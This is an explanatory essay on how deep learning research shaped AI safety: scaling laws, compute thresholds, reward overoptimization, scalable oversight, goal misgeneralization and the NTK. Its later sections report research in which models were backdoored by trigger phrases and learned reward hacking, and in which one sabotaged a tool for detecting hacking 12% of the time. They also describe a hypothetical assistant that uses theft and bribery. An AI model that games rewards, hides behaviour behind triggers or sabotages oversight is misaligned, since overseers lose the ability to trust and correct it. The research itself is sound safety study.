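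Hoffmann's fit had problems too. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per weight, but Chinchilla had used 20, and Hoffmann's two other methods also supported a ratio of roughly 20. Error margins as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded its constants too much.

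The re-fit restored the ratio of about 20, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also found the original advice robust. But the choice of constants still matters for forecasts. The original constants, even before rounding, predict a loss of 1.92 for Chinchilla, while the re-fit predicts 1.97. This gap is about twice the difference the re-fit predicts between Chinchilla and Gopher. The fitting procedure also involves several arbitrary choices. For example, *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the grid of 4,500 starting guesses in Hoffmann's method as entirely heuristic.

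Kaplan and colleagues had warned that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust their scaling laws. Their equations contradicted each other at around 9 × 10²³ training operations, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one had to fail by then. Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token, so the industry had reached the range where the laws were in doubt within two years.

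### What sets the exponents

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer what they describe as the first theory that predicts an exponent for modern language models trained on real datasets. It covers the case where only the amount of text limits performance. The argument has four steps:

1. Tokens that are far apart in a text are less closely related. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls roughly as n^−β.
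2. A dataset of P tokens gives only a noisy estimate of this correlation, with an error of about P^−1/2. A model can learn from tokens at distance n only if the correlation exceeds the error, so the usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)).
3. A longer context makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that still more context could remove falls as n^−γ.
4. Substituting the usable distance for n shows that the avoidable loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

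These β and γ describe the text and are separate from the constants in Hoffmann's formula. For a collection of simple machine-written stories, the team measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should therefore remove about 35% of the avoidable loss. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141, which corresponds to a reduction of about 28%. Both predictions agreed with the measured learning curves within the margins of error over most of the range tested.

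This is a derivation with a numerical test, which deep learning theory has rarely produced for language models. It still depends on measurements from trained networks, since the team estimated γ from its models' losses because counting every long context directly is infeasible. It also assumes that a network quickly learns to use everything within the usable distance. Experiments supported this assumption, but the theory doesn't explain why it holds. The usable distance in those experiments was a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can read prompts of over 100,000 tokens.

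Simon and colleagues cite this work as progress, but say that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings. Even with a complete explanation of the exponents, developers would know only how loss falls, not which abilities models gain as it does.

### Compute in company policies and law

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a very accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss. The company made the forecast shortly after the training run began, using none of the run's own results, only those of models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast GPT-4's success on many short programming problems. Some abilities were harder to predict. Larger models had been doing worse on a task that involved judging whether a gamble was wise without being swayed by how it turned out, but GPT-4 abruptly reversed the trend.

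Early company safety frameworks relied on the same regularity to decide when to test. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, called for tests of dangerous capabilities at every fourfold increase in "effective compute". OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for them at every doubling, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for every sixfold increase. Effective compute counts a better training method as the amount of extra compute that would have produced the same improvement. Calculating that amount requires a stable relationship between compute and performance.

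The formula can be used to estimate how much a model could improve between these tests. Using four times Chinchilla's compute to double both its size and its data would lower its loss by 0.034. This is slightly more than the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, so a noticeable change in ability could easily occur between two tests. The companies partly allowed for this by aiming for safety margins.

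Later revisions relied less on compute. Anthropic's 2024 version kept the fourfold interval but added a second trigger, six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's 2025 version covered every frontier model the company planned to release, regardless of how much compute it used. Both changes made sense because developers had found ways to improve a model substantially after pretraining.

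Legislators adopted fixed compute thresholds instead. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, among other duties. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the figure. California's 2025 frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations, and California's law also counts later fine-tuning. Chinchilla would have needed about 17 times its compute to reach the European threshold and 170 times to reach the American one.

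Compute thresholds are practical because developers can estimate compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model, and because the thresholds spare small developers. But a threshold set as a number of operations stays fixed while training methods improve, so models just below it may be more capable each year.

### From compute to capability

More compute does not always produce a more capable model. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2022 model with 530 billion weights and 270 billion training tokens, took about 8.6 × 10²³ operations to train. Chinchilla took roughly a third less and outperformed it on a wide range of tasks. GPT-5 may be a more recent example. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that it had taken less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

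Predicting ability from loss is also difficult. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict: they depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong choices as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 3%, with the rest spread over text that is not among the options. A larger model doubles the probability of the right answer to 4%. It still fails the question if the wrong answer rises to 5%, but passes if the wrong answer rises to only 3.5%. This adds to the problem of all-or-nothing scoring, which accounts for some apparent jumps in ability.

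Kaplan and colleagues anticipated the difficulty, comparing loss to the size of an economy, which can grow steadily without revealing which technologies are behind the growth. Reinforcement learning further weakens the connection between loss and capability, because a model trained to solve problems may become much better at them without becoming better at predicting ordinary text, which is all the loss formula covers.

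Compute used after training is another gap. Suppose a model succeeds at some harmful task in 5% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the user can recognise a success. One hundred attempts then give a 99.4% chance of at least one success. The risk rises with the number of attempts even though the model's weights and training compute stay the same, so an evaluator who allows only one attempt would seriously underestimate the danger from a user who keeps trying.

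A model's danger also depends on its safeguards, who has access to it, and what it tends to do, and the loss measures none of these. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, provided regulators can add others, but it is a poor substitute for the examination itself.

### When more optimization makes a model worse

Some researchers have looked for scaling laws in alignment itself. To train a model on human preferences, developers often first train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then optimize the main model to get high scores from the reward model. Because the reward model is imperfect, too much optimization teaches the main model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

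Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score as a stand-in for true quality.

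They expressed the amount of optimization as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. KL divergence is a measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. The gold score R followed one formula for best-of-n sampling, in which the developer generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most, and another for reinforcement learning:

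Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain from optimization, and β describes how quickly exploitation of the proxy's mistakes erodes it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the scores are:

| Answers sampled (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
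| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gold score is highest at d = α/(2β), or 2.5 in this example. Past that point, picking from more answers makes the chosen one worse on average, even though its proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which made the peak score predictable.

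Larger proxies and more comparison data reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger main model did not exploit the proxy noticeably more, which is somewhat reassuring, but the team compared only two sizes. The team also warned that the laws might fail for a model capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model. Developers most want a forecast for that case, which these experiments cannot provide. The experiments also exclude errors by human raters, because the team defined the gold model's judgements as correct.

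Other alignment methods train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. But a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

Mathematical theory has since explained part of the pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat alignment as choosing the best of many answers whose true qualities are independent draws from a bell curve. They prove that the average gain in quality cannot exceed

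σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of the rest. The best of m draws from a bell curve typically beats the average by about σ√(2 log m), so the benefit of additional comparisons shrinks rapidly. If p is 1%, raising M from 300,000 to 3 million raises this limit by only about 12%.

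The bound accounts for the initial rise with √K that Gao found, and it implies that the gain should also grow with the square root of log M, which Gao had not established. Experiments with a 70-billion-weight gold model and much smaller proxies supported this, with the law accounting for 97–99% of the variation. The theory also implies that K should grow in line with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes preference data and a larger one risks exploiting the proxy. However, the theory assumes that answers are independent draws from a bell curve, which real answers are not. The bound also limits only what is achievable, so it doesn't predict how far quality will fall when K is too large.

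Aouad and colleagues describe limiting divergence as the consensus method for avoiding overoptimization. That consensus is not due entirely to Gao's work, because developers were already penalizing KL divergence before 2022. In Gao's experiments, the penalty acted only like early stopping and did not improve the best result available at a given divergence. Gao's work turned a general worry about overoptimization into a measurable curve. There seems to be no public record of a developer using such a curve to decide when to stop training a deployed model.

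### Weaker overseers and rare failures

Developers may eventually need to supervise models that are better than they are at the work being supervised. Scalable oversight tries to make this possible, for instance by having a weaker trusted model check a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a contest between the overseer and the model it checks. Each side gets an Elo score, the kind used to rate chess players. The score rises linearly with general ability, but is flat for models too weak to play the game and for models that have mastered it. The framework fitted four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code.

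Under the standard Elo formula, the overseer's chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the stronger model's score minus the overseer's. An overseer 200 points behind succeeds 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind only 9%. One proposal is to proceed in stages, with each newly trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so adding stages can help or hurt. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, and the final model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. A single stage then succeeds 50% of the time. Two equal stages both succeed 58% of the time, but with four the figure falls back to 52%. Engels works out the best number of stages for different conditions.

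Such calculations could help a developer decide how large a step to take between models. But success in a game with clear rules may not predict success at catching a model that hides its mistakes in real research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Forecasts of rare failures come closer to predicting harm directly. If a model gives dangerous instructions in one of every million responses, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but a billion requests after release would produce about 1,000 failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates such risks by calculating, for each test query, the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it never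 does so in the test. It then tracks how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows, and extrapolates to the number expected after release.

The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the test, on behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work on loss, is a co-author. The method measures dangerous behaviour directly instead of inferring it from loss. But its forecasts concern a model that already exists, so they can inform a decision to release that model but not a decision to train a larger one. They also depend on future queries resembling the test queries, which an attacker's may not, and the developer has to name the behaviour in advance.

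### Theory, measurement and influence

Most scaling laws are fitted to measurements, so they belong to the empirical science of deep learning. Simon and colleagues compare them to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists found by measurement and explained later. The derivations by Cagnetta and Aouad are theory in the strict sense. They came after the main regularities were known, although Aouad and colleagues trace the square-root relationship to statistical work from 2016, before Gao measured it in language models. Jones's method depends on regularities in extreme values, which statisticians study in many fields, and doesn't require an explanation of how networks learn.

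Scaling laws have influenced safety at all four levels. They convinced many researchers that more capable models would keep arriving as compute grew, which made preparing for them more urgent. They led to research on forecasting abilities, reward overoptimization and oversight. Gao's setup, which uses a gold model in place of people, became a research tool that Aouad's team used again four years later. Scaling laws also helped shape the procedures that determine when developers must test their models. Work on induction heads and grokking has not visibly influenced such procedures.

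Compute thresholds would probably exist in some form without scaling laws, since compute is easy to count and expensive training runs attract attention anyway. But the laws gave regulators better grounds for expecting the largest runs to produce the most capable models, and gave companies a reason to set testing intervals as multiples of compute. They therefore count as an influence if the test is whether these practices would have come later, or been adopted with less confidence, without them. Almost all of that influence came from measurement, and companies began to tie testing less closely to compute once post-training could change a model's abilities without another large pretraining run.

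## Shortcut learning, underspecification and the idea of goal misgeneralization

Scaling laws influenced safety by giving companies numbers to plan around, whereas research on how networks generalize may have contributed an idea. Many safety researchers worry that a model could learn the wrong goal even if its developers reward exactly the right behaviour. They call this goal misgeneralization, and it closely resembles a failure that deep learning researchers had documented for years in image classifiers. Crediting deep learning research with the idea requires evidence that safety researchers got it from there.

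### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue that shortcut learning underlies many familiar failures. One classifier recognised cows on grass but not in unusual places such as a beach. Another seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and to base its prediction on how common pneumonia was there.

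"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new examples from the same source, but fails on examples that differ systematically. In the paper's toy experiment, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new images with this layout, but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. A person would have used shape, but location fitted the training images just as well, and so did the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

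Geirhos and colleagues explain the network's use of location by saying that networks learn the easiest solution, and that the architecture, data, loss and learning rule together determine which solution is easiest. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used location in this task. But they say that researchers understand these interactions poorly and can make strong claims only about simple cases. Until researchers can predict which solution will be easiest, the principle mostly explains shortcuts that people have already found.

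### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study a related problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, cases grow at the rate

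β − 1/D

The growth rate is 0.3 per day when β = 0.8 and D = 2, and also when β = 0.4 and D = 10, so the early data fit both pairs equally well. But in the standard model of epidemics, about 8% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 40% with the second.

A problem is underspecified when a sound model can score as well as a faulty one, so chance may determine which of them a developer gets. This is different from a flaw in the data that a model must learn to get the best test score. In one case, doctors had drawn on suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and a classifier came to rely on the ink. Because the marks reflected the doctors' judgement, the best-scoring model had to use them, and retraining would reproduce the defect.

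To find out whether this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The team also fine-tuned a much larger pretrained network 30 times. They then tested every copy on ordinary images and on distorted ones. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points:

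| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |

The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images also poorly predicted its score on distorted ones. If the data had determined a single bad rule, all the copies should have failed to about the same degree. The larger network was much more accurate on distorted images, but its copies still differed far more on them than on ordinary ones.

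Language models behaved similarly. The team made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions' scores, measured as a correlation with human ratings, all fell between 0.87 and 0.90. But they differed much more in how they linked professions to men or women, which a developer choosing by test score would not have noticed. The correlation between those links and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

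D'Amour and colleagues also mathematically analysed a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, in the limit of very many units and examples. Two such networks with different random weights have the same test error, but a small shift in the inputs, chosen to increase one network's error, can triple that error while barely affecting the other network. The derivation shows that this fragility can arise without any peculiarities of real photographs, although the experiments are much better evidence that it affects practical systems.

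### Learning the wrong goal in simple games

A misled classifier gives a wrong label, but a misled agent can use its skills over many steps to pursue the wrong goal, which is more worrying. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The paper uses the term for cases where an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize something other than the reward it was trained on.

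Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was correct, but in training the agent could earn it equally well by learning to go right as by learning to get the coin.

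Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of them greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and more variation helped further. A little variation was not always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. It kept relying on location even when the researchers scattered the cheese around the corner during training, unless the area was quite large.

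Other experiments produced different kinds of mistake:

- An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalized by colour instead of shape.
- Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Its training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

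Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). In one example, they prompted the language model Gopher with ten worked arithmetic problems, each with two unknown quantities. In these problems, the model asks the user for the missing values before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" It behaved as if it had to question the user at least once before answering.

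They also found a case that nobody had designed as a demonstration. An agent in a three-dimensional world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could learn the order by following an expert bot. When it was paired with a bot that visited the spheres in a bad order, it kept following, even though it could observe its mounting penalties, and it scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

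Shah and colleagues also repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that placing the training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere at test time. But they caution that they built many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

### Where the idea came from

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described the idea of goal misgeneralization ten months before the paper on shortcuts by Geirhos and colleagues. Its example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. Moved to mazes with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might skilfully seek out the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a system's "capabilities might generalize while its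 objective does not". The dates and citations do not support the view that safety researchers took the idea from the work on shortcuts and gave it a more alarming name.

Hubinger and colleagues came to the idea differently, through a concern about mesa-optimizers, which are networks that run a search of their own. Training selects such a network by its outputs, so it may end up with any objective that produced good outputs in training. Inner alignment is the problem of making that objective match the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative, and their argument relied mostly on thought experiments and an analogy with evolution, which favoured reproduction but produced people who care about food and friendship. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of such concerns back to at least 2016.

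Deep learning research provided background and supporting analogies, but the safety researchers came up with the central distinction between capabilities and objectives themselves. Hubinger and colleagues compared their problem to the reason classifiers fail to generalize or misclassify adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to cause a wrong answer. They also cited work on the bias of networks towards simple functions. Researchers had published on misleading cues in image datasets long before Geirhos and colleagues collected the cases under one name.

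The later experiments drew on both lines of work. Langosco and colleagues credit the distinction to Hubinger's paper and a 2019 piece by one of its co-authors, and took the ideas for two of their games from safety researchers. They cite Geirhos and D'Amour as related work, and use Geirhos to help explain why an agent might find a proxy easier to learn than the real goal. Shah and colleagues cite D'Amour but not Geirhos, even though they discuss the same pneumonia classifier as Geirhos. CoinRun came from mainstream research. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents cope with new levels, and the safety researchers changed only the coin's position.

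Ideas also travelled from AI safety to deep learning research. Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as a kind of shortcut, citing a 2016 paper on AI safety. Safety researchers supplied the concept of goal misgeneralization, so the claim that it descends from deep learning research is mostly wrong. Deep learning research contributed the test environments, many examples of similar failures and a better understanding of why they are common, which made it much easier to take a speculative concern seriously.

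### What the concept adds, and the trouble with goals

Goal misgeneralization is a special case of failure under distribution shift, when a model is used on data unlike its training data. The usual remedy, giving the model a better understanding of the world, can make this kind of failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. If its model of the world is poor, it makes mistakes such as getting stuck in an unfamiliar maze, and improving that model helps. If its model of reward is wrong, improving its model of the world makes it more effective at reaching the wrong outcome, which is more harmful than getting stuck.

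The concept also helps developers distinguish two problems that they might otherwise confuse and that need different fixes. In reward hacking, the reward favours the wrong behaviour, so the developer should fix the reward. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, but the training situations do not distinguish the intended goal from others. A better reward would not have helped the CoinRun agent, because every route that reached the coin also reached the end of the level.

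A sceptic can object that the "goal" exists only in the observer's description. Hubinger and colleagues themselves point out that even a bottle cap trivially has an objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Geirhos and colleagues warn against attributing high-level abilities to a network when a shortcut would explain its behaviour. By that standard, the CoinRun agent may have no goal and may only have learned to press the right-hand key.

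Langosco and colleagues tried to make the question precise. They compared two probabilities for the path an agent takes:

p(path | the agent pursues some goal) > p(path | the agent follows a fixed rule)

If the inequality holds on average and the agent still earns little reward, Langosco and colleagues count the behaviour as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, their test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for its target's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that had only memorised a route and got stuck. The definition is sensible, but it depends on which goals and rules the researcher considers and how likely they assume each is beforehand. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

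Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by treating a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. To exclude plain incompetence, they also require that a little further tuning could make the model do what its designers intended. On this definition, a classifier that labels dogs in the snow as wolves has the goal of detecting snow. The definition is easy to apply, but for image classifiers it adds little to the older idea of a shortcut.

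A goal is a useful description of an agent if it predicts what the agent will do next. To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. Two parts of the same small system had therefore learned different proxies. Describing the agent's goal as moving right predicts its movements well, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the whole network has a single goal.

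Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant that learns to get people to approve its code, and later does so through theft and bribery. This scenario requires a goal stable enough to guide new plans in very different circumstances. A running character in a video game shows that an agent can remain skilled while pursuing an unintended objective, but it is weak evidence about how a far more capable system would plan.

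### Training on situations that tell goals apart

The most obvious remedy is more varied training. Shah and colleagues found that this also worked in a grid world where an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always faced monsters, so they learned to favor shields too strongly and kept collecting them after destroying every monster. Agents trained on 100-step episodes also had periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on the full 200 steps.

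But developers have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting the coin-seeking agent, tries to avoid this problem by letting the agent keep learning on the test levels without reward information. That requires access to the new situation before the agent's mistakes cause serious harm.

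*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, published in 2025 by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, takes a more mathematical approach. Regret is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent gets:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

Ordinary training maximizes the average score. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 0.1% of levels and is worth 1 point. An agent that always runs to the end then loses at most 0.001 points on average, and imperfect training may never correct this. Minimax-regret training tries to minimize the regret on whichever levels are worst for the agent. The same agent can have a regret of 1 on a level with a displaced coin, so training focuses on these levels however rare they are.

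Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved, in their formal setting, that goal misgeneralization can persist when training approximately maximizes the average score, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst expected regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly chosen levels, although they did not always find the ideal policy. These methods still need training levels that expose the wrong goal, and an estimate of the best possible score. Both are much harder to supply for a general assistant than for a maze. Even so, the proof directly addresses a safety problem, which the concept of goal misgeneralization helped define.

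### Emergent misalignment and reward hacking

Researchers have found a more surprising form of unwanted generalization in language models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and does not warn the user. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by praising the idea of AI enslaving people and giving malicious advice. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the figure was about 6%.

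In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and the same code did not produce the broad misbehaviour. The misbehaviour therefore depended on the apparent intent behind the answers as well as on the code. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. Without the trigger, that model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time, so an evaluator who did not know the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

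This resembles underspecification, because "write insecure code here" and "act maliciously" both fit the training examples. But it is not a clear case of goal misgeneralization, because the examples were themselves bad and the fine-tuned model did not consistently pursue one alternative goal, as most of its answers were still acceptable. Betley and colleagues report that they discovered the effect by accident, so the older concept helps describe their finding but did not lead them to it.

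*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, then examined how such misbehaviour might arise from a developer's own training. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments that were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave on unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

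After standard safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation, but misalignment remained on tasks where it acted as an agent. Underspecification makes this a risk, because good answers in chat do not determine how a model will act elsewhere. A more varied set of safety examples helped, as did inoculation prompting, in which the developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its broader misalignment fell by 75–90%, probably because cheating with permission no longer fits a malicious character better than a cooperative one.

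These experiments combine two problems that the CoinRun work kept separate. The reward function wrongly rewarded cheating, and the model then generalized from cheating to sabotage. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explicitly allows for such combinations. However, the experiments are more closely related to the earlier work on emergent misalignment, and the permission to cheat in inoculation prompting serves much the same purpose as the security-class context in Betley's control.

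### How far the influence reaches

The concept has clearly changed what safety researchers believe. Those who accept it no longer assume that a correct reward is enough to produce an aligned agent, and they have a reason to test whether an agent's skills and aims generalize together. The concept has also shaped research agendas. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats goal misgeneralization as one of two general ways training for reward could produce a misaligned agent, and the work on minimax regret would be hard to explain without it. Researchers now also use the altered games as research tools.

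The concept of goal misgeneralization has had a much less certain influence on deployed models. Anthropic has reported using inoculation prompting in training Claude, but this change in procedure is due mainly to experiments on language models. Developers would also have had ordinary reasons to vary their training data even if nobody had named goal misgeneralization. Nobody has shown that a developer held back or retrained a deployed model after using the concept to predict a particular wrong goal.

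Such a prediction would require the missing theory of inductive bias. Shah and colleagues say that their account "does not predict in advance" whether training will produce the intended goal or another one. They advise developers to look for situations in which the two goals would lead to different behaviour. Such situations are easy to think of when the intended goal is a coin at the end of a corridor, but developers of a general assistant may not know which alternative goals to consider.

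## Infinitely wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

If developers could calculate a network's inductive bias, they would know before training whether an agent would learn to fetch the coin or run to the end of the level. Mathematicians can do this calculation for an idealized network in which every layer has infinitely many units and the weights follow a certain scaling convention. For such a network, an exact formula gives the function that training will produce. Some people in AI safety hoped the formula would describe real networks closely enough to predict how they generalize.

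### Deriving the kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, discovered the result. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, gave a version that is easier to follow. It replaces the network's output f with a straight-line approximation around the initial weights θ₀:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

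Here ∇f(x, θ₀) lists how fast the output for input x changes as each weight changes. The approximation is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of the input.

Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the training examples, and the steps are very small. If yᵢ is the right answer for example xᵢ, gradient descent moves the weights at the rate

dθ/dt = −η Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ, θ₀)

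Substituting this into the approximation gives the effect of training on the output for any input x:

df(x)/dt = −η Σ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ₀) · ∇f(x′, θ₀)

K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Under the NTK, two inputs are similar if changing the weights to raise the output for one also raises it for the other.

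The values of K for every pair of training examples form a square table, or matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns of error across the examples that shrink independently of one another. If a pattern has eigenvalue λ and size c, then dc/dt = −ηλc, and so

c(t) = c(0) e^(−ηλt)

Take two very similar training examples. Let K be 50.5 for each example with itself and 49.5 for the pair. One eigenvector is the error that the two examples share, with eigenvalue 100, and the other is the difference between their errors, with eigenvalue 1. If the right answers are 3 and 1, the outputs start at zero and η = 1, training goes like this:

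| Time | Output for first example | Output for second example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.046 | 2.02 | 1.93 |
| 4.6 | 2.99 | 1.01 |

By time 0.046, the network has removed 99% of the shared error and outputs roughly 2 for both inputs. Removing 99% of the difference takes a hundred times as long. Jacot and colleagues see this ordering as a reason to stop training early, before a network fits the slow patterns, which are more likely to be noise.

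The final output for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, and we can compute it without running gradient descent. In this case the weights are 1.02 and −0.98, so a new input with similarities of 50.3 and 49.7 gets an output of 1.02 × 50.3 − 0.98 × 49.7 = 2.6.

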